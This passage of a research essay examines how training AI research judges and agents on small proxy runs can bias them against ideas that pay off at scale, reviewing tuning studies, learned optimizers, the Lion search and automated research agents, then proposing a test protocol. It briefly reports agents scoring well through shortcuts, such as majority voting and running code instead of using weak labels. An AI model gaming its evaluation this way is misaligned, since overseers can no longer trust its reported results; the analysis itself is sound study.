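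This case shows a risk in training a research judge with rewards based on extrapolation. A reward computed from the fitted curves at a large enough target scale could favour either design, even with the same runs, depending on one assumption in the fitting program.

### Why identical settings misrank datasets

Tuning can mislead teams that choose training data in a different way. They usually train the same small model on each candidate dataset with identical settings, but the team that trains the large model will tune its settings for whichever dataset it receives. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best dataset is therefore the one with the lowest loss under its own best settings, and that comparing datasets under one shared set of settings often fails to identify it.

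One test compared DCLM, a filtered web dataset, with a version that removes repeated text more strictly. A 125-million-parameter model did better with DCLM at one learning rate and with the stricter version at a slightly higher one. The same problem appeared with a 1-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.003, a 70:30 mixture of higher- and lower-scoring web text ranked first among six mixtures. With the best learning rate for each mixture, the 70:30 mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of an even split.

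A single training step shows how the order can change. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on the validation text by approximately

−η·a + ½·η²·b

Here a measures how well a step that fits the training text also fits the validation text, and b measures how sharply the validation loss curves along that step. At a low learning rate, the dataset with the larger a gives the lower validation loss. If it also has the larger b, the other dataset gives the lower loss once the learning rate η exceeds 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂).

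Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore propose training the small models at a very low learning rate, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴. The formula explains why the ranking of datasets can change, but not why the ranking at a low rate should match the ranking after tuning. To argue that it should, they prove a result for a simple kind of network in which only the last layer learns. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide network.

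The experimental evidence is more persuasive. The researchers built 23 data recipes that varied the mix of sources, the quality filter and the removal of duplicates, and also included three public datasets. For each recipe, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the larger models, which had 774 million and 1 billion parameters. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. When the small models were trained with standard learning rates, the rank correlation between their ordering of the recipes and that of the tuned 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75 for all three families of small model. With low learning rates, it was above 0.92. A team that kept only the top few recipes from the small runs at standard learning rates could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given.

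The small models were the same size in both conditions, so the errors that the lower rate removed came from the models' settings, not their size. The rankings also varied less between random seeds. They held up across a range of batch sizes and weight decays, with correlations above 0.90. In a smaller test with 14 recipes, the correlation stayed above 0.85 when the small models were trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

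A low learning rate will not fix every proxy run, though. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested it only for comparing datasets, and it would make little sense for an idea that helps by allowing a higher learning rate. Every model also trained on its text only once. The filters described earlier lost their advantage when models trained on the same text many times, so this experiment could not have revealed that kind of reversal. It also does not show that the rankings hold beyond 1 billion parameters.

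### What to check before blaming scale

The most informative check is to tune the idea and the baseline separately at the proxy size. Each of Lourie's 4-million-parameter runs takes less than an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 settings for each program would take at most about 500 GPU-hours. If the idea's gain disappears, scale was not the problem. If it survives, the team should tune both programs at the larger sizes too, since errors at the smallest and largest sizes distort the slope most. Lourie and colleagues recommend trying many settings at sizes where runs take little compute and only a few at the largest sizes, where models are less sensitive to the settings, though they have not yet tested their formula for dividing the compute. Checking every idea in a judge's training set this way would take too much compute for any team, but a team could check a sample.

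Models of different sizes should also be trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. If every model is trained on 1 billion tokens, a 10-million-parameter model gets 100 tokens per parameter and a 1-billion-parameter model gets one, so a change in results that seems to come from size may come from undertraining. This made it look as if mixtures of experts would lose to dense models at scale. Even a matched ratio may suit one idea better than another. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the most efficient ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter with Adam and 7.4 with Muon, so if a result is close, the ideas should be compared again, each at its own best ratio.

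The team should also rerun the winning settings with new random seeds before comparing them, because the best score among 256 settings is partly luck. Lourie and colleagues kept the seeds fixed, which makes settings easier to compare but cannot show how much a narrow lead depends on the seed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which draws on 485 published models, reports that results vary so much between seeds that training several small models is sometimes more useful than training one large one.

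At the target scale a team usually can't afford a search, so it needs a rule for carrying its settings up from the small model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the general form:

best large setting = best small setting × (reference large setting / reference small setting)

The reference settings come from theory and are meant to keep the signals inside the network, and the changes that training makes to them, about the same size as the network grows. Under the rules that Qiu and colleagues used, when a model becomes four times as wide with the same number of layers, the learning rate for its hidden layers falls to a quarter with AdamW but stays about the same with Muon. Weight decay falls to a quarter with both. To check the resulting settings, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models, and the loss never improved. That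 check takes only a few runs, and a team should do it for the idea as well as for the baseline.

Such rules have limits. Qiu and colleagues recommend more careful study when width changes by more than a factor of ten. In later stages of training, there may be no reliable rule. One such stage is direct preference optimization, which trains a finished language model on pairs of better and worse answers. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) finds that good settings for this method transfer unreliably between model sizes and families. A short run of the target model could be a better guide to its settings than the best settings from a neighbouring size.

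These checks are harder to apply to failures that other teams have published. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce the results. A judge trained on published comparisons may therefore learn from tuning errors that nobody can now identify.

### What survives good tuning

Even when designs are well tuned, some improve faster with compute than others. Chen and colleagues tuned each of their transformer designs separately and still measured gains that grew with compute. Pre-norm's advantage over post-norm also grew over the range that Lourie and colleagues tested, even though post-norm had a longer tuning search at the smaller sizes. A judge trained on proxy runs would undervalue these ideas.

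Accounting for tuning weakens the evidence that some ideas lose part of their advantage at scale. The decline in Muon's speedup disappeared under Qiu's rules, although the group that first measured the decline had also tuned carefully. The reversals in data filtering are harder to attribute to poor tuning, because they follow from how often a model has to repeat its text and how much junk it has room to absorb, which better settings do not change.

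A judge should also give some weight to ease of tuning, because a team that can do only one large run may reasonably prefer an idea that works with roughly the right settings to one that is slightly better but needs a long search. Proxy runs exaggerate the advantage of easy tuning when the idea that is harder to tune in them becomes easy to tune at scale, as pre-norm did. Much of the difficulty of tuning post-norm remained at 134 million parameters.

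Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model, with the training data held fixed. Two models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar abilities, so an idea that lowers the loss is worth having. When the data changes, a lower loss may not mean a more capable model. Low learning rates help with part of this problem, since they also improved the dataset rankings on most of the benchmarks that Wang, Wu and colleagues tried. But neither method covers repeated text, where the clearest reversals have appeared.

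## What systems rewarded on small runs have learned

Some ideas lose their advantage at scale even with good tuning, but a system rewarded on small runs will not necessarily learn to prefer them. It may learn things that work at any size, or go wrong for reasons unrelated to size. The oldest evidence comes from optimizers, because researchers were training them on small tasks and searching for them automatically years before language models could propose research ideas.

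### VeLO, an optimizer trained on small tasks

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced the usual hand-written optimizer with a small neural network that takes the gradients and a few other statistics from the model being trained and outputs a change to each parameter. They trained this network on randomly generated tasks for about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips. In each task, VeLO trained a model from start to finish, and the final training loss was its score. Some tasks took over a thousand times longer than others, so the team picked quick ones more often to save compute. VeLO therefore learned mostly from small models, as a judge trained on proxy runs would.

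On 83 test tasks that each take under an hour on one chip, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and it was more than four times as fast on about half of them. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 runs that tried different settings for a hand-designed optimizer.

VeLO's lead disappeared on larger models. On smaller vision transformers, it matched or beat an Adam set-up that researchers had been tuning for over a year. It began to fall behind at about 300 million parameters and was clearly worse at 650 million. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned competing optimizer at every step count, even though each VeLO step used four times as much data. Metz and colleagues put VeLO's limit at roughly 500 million parameters and note that few of its training tasks used models even 5% of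 that size.

VeLO also had trouble with long runs. Its training had included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, it did far better than the baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 steps or more its performance got worse, both in absolute terms and relative to the baseline.

VeLO doesn't choose between ideas, so strictly speaking it can't have a scale bias, but it did better than hand-designed optimizers on small models and worse on large ones. When Metz and colleagues used it to train a 100-million-parameter language model, many runs diverged because the signals inside the network kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them accurately. A little weight decay fixed this. They think the growth happened because the language model was so much larger than the tasks VeLO was trained on. Presumably those small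 tasks ended before such growth did any harm, so VeLO's training didn't reward preventing it. Training a judge on the results of short runs would likewise do little to reward choosing ideas that keep long runs stable.

All of this happened despite 4,000 months of computing, which fits the statistical argument that adding more small runs does not remove the bias.

### Repairs to learned optimizers

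VeLO learns its own step-size schedule, so users have to specify the length of the run in advance. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It* (2023) lists this requirement as a caveat. The most successful fix was to remove the schedule.

*Celo* (2025) reports that learned optimizers had generally transferred better when trained with more compute. It describes one trained for only 24 GPU-hours on a small, fixed set of tasks, with a design meant to improve transfer. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with images only 8 pixels across. They then used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, which they count as a task a million times larger. The optimizer stayed stable and did at least as well as AdamW with the same amount of tuning.

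Celo2 learns only how to turn gradients into an update. The user chooses the step size by trying several learning rates on each new task, and a standard schedule lowers it during training. Celo2 also rescales every update to a standard size, so the network can't learn step sizes that suit only tiny models. Moudgil and colleagues say the original Celo failed on large tasks because its schedule was learned. The final version of Celo2 also uses Muon's method of evening out updates, but a simpler version without it still trained a 124-million-parameter language model stably.

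If this diagnosis is right, these optimizers learned a sound update rule but poor settings from small tasks, and the settings caused most of the failure at scale. That is encouraging for research judges, because a team can tune settings separately. But Moudgil and colleagues compared possible designs by how well the optimizers worked beyond their training tasks, so information about larger runs shaped Celo2 through the researchers' choices, though not through its training. Others have had less success with a similar approach. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that optimizers also trained on four tiny image tasks transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

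### The search that found Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google researchers found the Lion optimizer by searching over short programs instead of training a network. They built the programs from a set of 45 mathematical functions and started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step, the search picked two programs at random, added a randomly changed copy of the better one, and discarded the oldest program in the population. A program's score came from a small training run that took less than 20 minutes on one chip. A single search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but many were equivalent, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed a training run.

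To see whether the winning programs would transfer, the team also tested them on a task about 500 times larger. Performance there improved at first and then got worse, while the score on the small task kept rising. The team calls this meta-overfitting. It began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Of 50 searches, half began to meta-overfit early, and those that did so late tended to produce programs that transferred better.

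This is the clearest evidence that continued selection on small runs can worsen results at a larger scale. It doesn't cleanly demonstrate scale bias, because a program can also win late in a search by luck or by suiting one particular task, and either could worsen results on the larger task. Testing the late winners on new tasks of the original size would separate these explanations, because failure there could not be due to size.

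Chen, Liang and colleagues dealt with meta-overfitting by testing promising programs on a task 10 times larger than the original. Only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times larger. They then simplified the winner by hand, deleting steps that made no difference to the results, such as an arcsine. The result was Lion, which tracks a running average of the gradients and moves every parameter up or down by the same amount.

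The funnel removes ideas whose gains vanish early, but it misses ideas that lose in small runs and would win in large ones, because they never enter it. Its tests also stop well short of the scale of the target tasks, which could be more than 10,000 times larger than the original task.

How well Lion itself transferred depends on the task. In image models trained from scratch on ImageNet, its advantage over AdamW grew from 0.58 percentage points at 22 million parameters to 1.96 at 87 million. After pretraining on a much larger collection, the advantage shrank from 0.78 points at 305 million parameters to 0.26 at 1.9 billion. (The larger models in that comparison had a different baseline optimizer and more data, and their accuracy was already above 90%, so this is not a clean measurement of a slope.)

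In language models, Lion's advantage at first seemed to grow with model size. On a collection of books, it was 1.5 times as fast as AdamW at 336 million parameters and twice as fast at 731 million. But when the team trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, Lion's loss was no different from Adafactor's, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. Lion still scored higher on benchmarks, but its lead shrank as the models grew, from 1.0 points at 1.1 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7.5 billion on tests of text generation, and from 0.7 to 0.4 on tests of understanding. Wen, Hall and colleagues later found in their optimizer benchmark that Lion fell further behind AdamW as models grew.

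Lion was therefore a real discovery that transferred to some large image models, but the funnel failed to filter out an idea whose advantage in language modelling mostly faded. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, advises testing any optimizer found this way especially carefully across model sizes.

### A language model rewarded for its ideas

VeLO and Lion are rules for updating parameters. Si and colleagues trained a language model that proposes research ideas in words, which makes it much closer to a research judge than either rule is. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, separately on two tasks.

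In the first task, the model proposed improvements to a program that trains a 124-million-parameter language model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The reward was 1 divided by the final loss. In the second task, it proposed improvements to a reinforcement learning program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The reward was that model's accuracy on a separate set of problems. A coding model implemented every idea, and ideas that failed to run received a reward of zero. Each round of training used 128 ideas on the first task and 256 on the second.

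The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of the first task, and from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of the second, but the best idea in each round did not get better over time on either task. On the first task, this pattern reflected the narrowing described earlier, in which two simple ideas came to make up 119 of 128 proposals.

The size of the rewards helps to explain this. The original pretraining program reached a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best loss in the study, which came from a separate search, was 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. So the largest improvement added 0.011 to the reward, while getting an idea to run at all added about 0.307.

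| Proposal | Chance that it runs | Loss if it runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless change | 100% | 3.255 | 0.307 |
| An idea as good as the best in the study | 95% | 3.141 | 0.302 |
| The same idea, harder to code | 80% | 3.141 | 0.255 |

An idea as good as the best in the study has to run successfully more than 96% of the time to receive a higher reward, on average, than a change that does nothing. The average reward could also have risen without any idea getting better. If every working idea had only matched the original program, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would have produced the whole rise.

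The model also wrote less and less reasoning before each idea. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning more often failed to run, and they suspect that training therefore steered the model away from complicated ideas.

The second task's reward was less lopsided. The original program scored 48.0% and the best idea in the study scored 69.4%, so an idea that good would need to run only about 70% of the time to get a higher average reward than a harmless change. Yet the best reward did not improve on this task either, so crashes may not be the full explanation. Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies: showing the model earlier results, rewarding length and penalising similar ideas. They stopped after seeing no clear early benefit.

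The model learned to favour safe, simple ideas, which is a different fault from scale bias. It would probably have learned the same preference from runs with 10 billion parameters if crashed runs had still received zero reward. A model could also have a strong scale bias and still propose a wide variety of ideas. Testing for scale bias here would require running both the ideas the model came to favour and the ones it abandoned at a larger scale. Si and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that the best ideas from their small runs might not help larger models.

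The two faults could still compound each other. Mixture-of-experts layers are harder to code than a new normalisation layer, and their advantage grows with compute, so a model that avoids difficult code would tend to miss them. Nobody has measured how often ideas that are harder to code also gain more from scale.

The separate search, which used stronger models and did not retrain them, found better ideas. On the pretraining task, it cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. On the mathematics task, the winning idea dropped two standard safeguards that limit how much one update can change the model. A short run of a small model is a weak test of whether those safeguards are needed, so this result needs checking at a larger size as much as the trained model's results do.

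### Agents that keep whatever works

Most automated research systems leave the language model's parameters unchanged. An agent edits a training program, runs it and keeps the edit if the result improves, so small runs shape the program and the agent's notes.

The best-known system of this kind is autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In its standard form, an agent trains a small language model on one GPU for five minutes at a time. According to its documentation, this finds the best model that a particular computer can train in that time, which is a narrower goal than finding what works in general.

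Even so, its best-known result did transfer. In March 2026, Karpathy left the agent working for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, a small open-source chatbot project. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026). Combined, those changes cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Blockchain News gives the same figures. The speedup is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12. Nanochat makes deeper models wider too, so the 24-layer model has about eight times as many parameters in its layers as the 12-layer one. If the training data grew in proportion, the compute grew about 64-fold.

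This is a successful transfer over a sizeable increase in scale, but the reports give only the combined effect on the larger model, so it is unknown how each change's gain varied with scale. Some of the 20 changes could have lost most of their gain, or done slight harm, while others made up for them. Most seem to have been adjustments to existing parts, such as the refinements to attention and regularisation mentioned in The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026). Transfer was also a condition of acceptance, since the nanochat project asks contributors for changes that work across its whole range of depths.

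Short timed runs can also reward changes for the wrong reasons. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that found seven improvements to a similar program with a limit of 300 seconds per run. Some of the improvements fitted more training steps into the 300 seconds, which helps much less in a run with a fixed number of tokens. Another widened the model from 50 to 94 million parameters and lowered the loss by 0.0036 bits per byte. That change also corrected a learning rate that had been too low for the narrower model, so part of its benefit may have come from the learning rate rather than the extra width.

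Sometimes the only improvements available come from tuning settings. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) compares an agent that could change anything with one that could change only the settings. On English text, changes to the architecture produced most of the improvement. On text descriptions of molecules, the settings-only agent did better, with a loss of 0.581 against 0.586 for the unrestricted agent.

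The hour-long runs in *Auto-Research Arena* show in more detail how such programs fare with longer training. The searches used 10-minute runs to look for programs that reached a set quality with less time, fewer tokens or fewer updates. The table compares six of the winners with their starting program. "Saving" is the reduction in time, tokens or updates, whichever the search was meant to minimise, at equal quality.

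| Resource minimised | Search system | Saving after 30 minutes | Loss after 60 minutes (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |
| Starting program | none | none | 0.9295 |

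All six programs were ahead after 30 minutes and behind after 60. The researchers attribute this to the learning rate. In the two programs they examined most closely, it had fallen to its minimum within 24 to 27 minutes, so the models had almost stopped learning. Without this simpler explanation, the totals might seem to prove that short runs select ideas that fail later.

The ideas held up much better. The researchers gave an agent a library of discoveries from all the searches and let it choose, change and combine them, this time with one-hour runs. The new program reached 0.9112 with the same number of parameters as the starting program, which had reached 0.9295. As with Celo2, the settings from short runs did not transfer, but many of the ideas did with adjusted settings. These tests show the effect of longer training but not of larger models, because all the hour-long comparisons with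 known model sizes used about 50 million parameters.

### Training choices that reversed in a larger model

The architecture agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* ran roughly a hundred experiments on an unusual vision transformer over about ten weeks, keeping each change that improved accuracy and undoing the rest. When it moved from a 5.8-million-parameter model to a 22-million-parameter one, three of its choices turned out to be wrong, including the one about mixup.

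| Technique | Effect in the smaller model (percentage points) | Effect in the larger model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending two images) | Removing it: +0.68 | Adding it: +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (training on less certain answers) | Removing it: +0.13 | Adding it: +0.30 |
| Drop-path (skipping layers at random) | Removing it: +0.46 | Removing it: −0.60 |

The three reversals are hardly independent, because all three techniques make it harder for a network to memorise its training images. A larger network can memorise more, so it makes sense that the techniques became useful. But the new dataset had 100 categories instead of 10, which left 500 training images per category instead of 5,000, and that also makes memorisation a bigger problem. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the larger network from that of the new dataset. The label-smoothing differences are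 also small enough that they could be due to chance.

After the change, the agent did not recheck its old choices until a person prompted it, and it then needed several experiments to recover. Nobody had trained this agent on its results, so its preferences existed only as entries in a log, which made them easy to correct. The case study recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the main findings when those conditions change. A trained judge would store the same findings in its parameters, with no record of the scale they came from.

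The agent undid any change that didn't help in its first test, so it would have discarded an idea that does nothing at 5.8 million parameters but helps at 22 million. According to the case study, this rule accounts for most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps, which means such a preference can appear without any training on rewards. When a bold idea failed, the agent went back to minor changes for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

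### Anthropic's automated researcher

Chen, Liang and colleagues report that Google put Lion into production in systems such as the model that predicts clicks on search ads. A discovery by Anthropic's automated researcher did less well when the company tried it in production. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

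On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The team then applied two of the discovered methods to mathematics and coding data, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. It failed on code because it relied on what the strong model had already learned, and this model had learned much less about code. Part of this method's success therefore depended on a particular combination of model and data.

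The production test used Claude Sonnet 4 and another of the best methods, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiments. This method estimates which of the weak model's labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own predictions. In production, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. A team relying on the small experiments would have expected a much larger improvement.

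Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this failure to Sonnet's opinions on the production data, which were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they asked for those opinions poorly. They had tried only a forced choice between two answers, without letting the model reason first. Scale bias would cause a similar failure, but this result doesn't show that model size was the reason, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. They also tested only one method. The result does show that success in small experiments can disappear in production.

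They do describe how small models could mislead a search in the other direction. In their experiments, ideas that used reinforcement learning or taught the strong model through examples in its prompt mostly failed. They attribute this to the limited abilities of small models and think such ideas might work on more capable ones. If so, a judge trained on these results would learn to reject ideas with high scale slopes, though they have not tested this.

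Some of the high scores came from shortcuts rather than better methods. On mathematics, the agents found that the most common answer was usually right. On code, they ran the programs to see which worked instead of learning from the weak model's labels. These shortcuts also worked on the harder problems the team had set aside to test generalisation. A method can therefore pass a test on new problems and still be useless elsewhere, whatever the size of the model.

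When the agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few, such as having the model learn from its own answers. Giving each agent a different starting direction largely prevented this and led to higher scores. This remedy is simpler than any Si and colleagues tried, but it has not been tested on a model that is being trained on the reward.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train a judge on results from one scale and compare its preferences with results from a much larger scale. No published experiment appears to have done this with a language-model judge, though two come fairly close.

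*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly improved its own harness, the program that organises a language model's work. To save money, the system ran on a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, while selecting improvements. The final harness also helped two stronger models on a set of programming contests. On a set of machine-learning competitions it helped less, and for the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, the difference was within the margin of error. The selected improvements mostly transferred from a weak model to strong ones, but the experiment varied the models' ability, not the size of the training runs that the agent's ideas were meant to improve.

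Guo and colleagues come closer. They trained an agent to choose settings and architectures for language models, using low-compute experiments, and tested it on high-compute ones. Before training, the agent made a typical extrapolation mistake. It had seen that longer runs went with higher learning rates, ignored the effect of model size, and picked the highest rate available for a 536-million-parameter model when it should have picked a lower one. Guo and colleagues report that training taught the agent principles that still worked in the high-compute experiments, such as how to balance the parts of an architecture.

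Learning from small experiments can improve decisions about large ones, at least when the decision is about configuration. Good settings often change with scale in a regular way, which gives an agent a pattern to learn. New research ideas may have no such pattern. Guo and colleagues measured how good the agent's choices were, but not whether its mistakes favoured options that do relatively well in small runs.

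Nobody has yet shown that a language model trained to judge written ideas learns to prefer those with low scale slopes. VeLO and the Lion search make this scale bias plausible, because both show that optimising for small tasks can produce something that does worse on large ones, but neither involved a model that judges written ideas.

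## Testing a trained judge for scale bias

A team that has trained a judge on proxy runs can test it for scale bias by asking it about ideas whose results at larger sizes are already known. The test has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of ideas that someone has measured at three or more sizes.
2. Score the judge separately on crossover pairs.
3. Estimate how much weight the judge gives to scale slope, before and after training.
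4. Train copies of the judge on rewards from runs of two sizes and compare their preferences.
5. Name different target scales in the prompt and check whether the judge's ranking changes as it should.

Steps 1 and 2 adapt published practice. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* both test judges on ideas kept out of training and separately score pairs in which a superficial feature points to the wrong idea. Steps 3 to 5 are proposed here and combine standard statistical and experimental methods.

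### Collecting pairs with known results at several sizes

The most useful public collection, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), covers training data. It contains 1,050 language models, trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The recipes differ in their sources, quality filters and removal of duplicates. Training took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁰ operations at the largest size. Below 1 billion parameters, the researchers stopped the second and third runs of each recipe after a quarter of the compute budget.

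Ranking the 25 recipes by their benchmark scores at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which recipe would score higher at 1 billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs. The smaller runs used about 2% as much compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none predicted the order more accurately than ranking at a single size with the same compute.

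That leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order, but many of them may not be true crossover pairs. Magnusson and colleagues report that the recipes' performance curves cross often and that these crossings are difficult to separate from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs differing only in seed can reach 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. Suppose one recipe is truly 1 point better at both sizes, and the team averages three runs of each recipe at each size. With that much noise, the worse recipe leads 27% of the time at each size, so the pair falsely appears to cross over 39% of the time. If the true difference is 4 points, a false crossover appears only 1.4% of the time.

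A stricter rule removes most false crossovers. The team counts a pair only if one idea leads in proxy runs and the other leads at the largest size, each by at least two standard errors. A pair that doesn't truly cross then passes less than 2.5% of the time. With three runs and the noise above, each lead has to be at least 3.3 points, though averaging over many benchmarks would lower this threshold. The gap at an intermediate size should fall between the gaps at the other two sizes. If it doesn't, poor tuning at one size is a likely cause, and the team should run the tuning checks described earlier before counting the pair.

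When Jaffe and Sherburn measured how predictable experiments are, they ran 24 of them nine times each with new seeds. They treat the resulting spread as a lower bound on the noise, because a coding agent can also implement the same description in subtly different ways. A team testing written ideas should therefore have some of them coded twice.

On some benchmarks small models score close to chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer is often a better guide to large models' accuracy than the small model's own accuracy. On two coding benchmarks, using this probability raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%. But a slope needs the same measurement at every size, because switching from probability in small runs to accuracy in large ones can look like a crossover.

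DataDecide can therefore supply test pairs for a judge of data recipes. It set training settings with formulas based on model size instead of tuning them for each recipe, and it has no pairs of optimizers or architectures. Other public suites are much smaller. According to Magnusson and colleagues, an earlier one called Pythia compared two recipes, which gives one pair, and two later ones compared six each, which gives fifteen pairs per suite. For other kinds of idea, a team can add individual crossovers that researchers have already measured, such as the filters ceasing to help when text is scarce.

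The judge's training data must not include the results it is tested on. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* used test pairs in which at least one idea was published after its base model's training data ended. It also used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each of which had taken researchers about 103 hours to carry out. The judge got 21 of those 33 pairs right (63.6%), which is only 1.6 standard deviations better than guessing, so a handful of unpublished ideas is too few for a reliable test.

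DataDecide appeared in April 2025, so current models may well have been trained on its results. But Magnusson and colleagues released the models they trained for it, so a team can run a new benchmark on those and get results that have not been published. The team should also describe each recipe without naming it, because a judge may have learned in training that a well-known dataset is good. People need to check these descriptions, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* found that about 4% of its automatically written summaries were incomplete and about 8% were wrong.

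The test needs measured results, not just expert opinion. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores models by how well they agree with experienced AI safety researchers about research proposals. This makes sense for proposals that are hard to verify, but it would not reveal a bias that the researchers share. Some test pairs should also be of kinds the judge never saw in training, because a bias could carry over to them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) trained a model to choose the better direction in long tasks, using questions with recorded outcomes, and the model's judgment also improved on tasks it had not seen.

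### Scoring crossover pairs separately

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tested its judge for shortcuts by splitting the test pairs according to a feature, such as length. A judge that relies on length will do well when the longer idea won and badly when the shorter one won. A language model proposed many more features, of which 289 were usable. The judge's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. One of the larger drops, from 80.6% to 62.0%, was for mechanisms tailored to a specific domain or task. Such mechanisms are close to the hand-built structure that Sutton warned about, but the pairs came from published comparisons with no larger runs to check them against, so the drop is not evidence of scale bias.

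To test for scale bias, the team splits the pairs by whether the winner in proxy runs also wins at the target scale. Pairs where it loses are called crossover pairs. Suppose that 60 of 200 pairs are crossover pairs, and that the judge is right on 18 of them and on 112 of the other 140. The table compares this judge with three others.

| Judge | Right on 140 ordinary pairs | Right on 60 crossover pairs | Overall accuracy |
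|---|---|---|---|
| The judge being tested | 112 | 18 | 65% |
| Equally accurate, with no scale bias | 91 | 39 | 65% |
| Repeats the proxy ranking exactly | 140 | 0 | 70% |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 50% |

The judge is wrong on 42 of the 60 crossover pairs, even though its overall accuracy is 65%. Guessing would give 30 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so 42 is about 3.1 standard deviations above that average. Noise in the judge's training pulls its accuracy on these pairs towards 50%, and only a systematic preference pushes it below that. The preference must be for low scale slopes, because the idea that leads in proxy runs and loses at the target scale always has the lower slope.

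Choosing the judge with the highest overall accuracy can mean choosing a biased one. The judge that repeats the proxy ranking has the highest score in the table, though it is wrong on every crossover pair.

The usual way of scoring judges would make pure guessing look like a severe scale bias. In both papers, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the right idea both times. A judge that guesses independently each time would get credit for a quarter of the pairs. On 60 crossover pairs that would be 15, fewer than the biased judge's 18. The team should instead average each pair's score over the two orders, so that picking the right idea only once counts as half right.

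The figure of 3.1 standard deviations also assumes that the 60 pairs are independent. In DataDecide each recipe appears in 24 pairs, so a single recipe that does unusually badly at scale could account for more than a third of 60 crossovers. Jaffe and Sherburn faced a similar problem because they had several runs of each model on only eight tasks. They estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks and then a random sample of runs within each task, and found that most of it came from the choice of tasks. A team testing a judge should likewise resample ideas rather than pairs.

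A smaller bias takes more pairs to detect. If a judge is right on 30% of crossover pairs, the team needs about 47 independent pairs to detect the bias four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. If the judge is right on 40%, the team needs about 200.

### Measuring the weight on scale slope

Splitting the pairs uses only the order of the ideas. A regression also uses the size of their gains, and it includes ideas that never cross over. The team asks the judge to score each idea and fits

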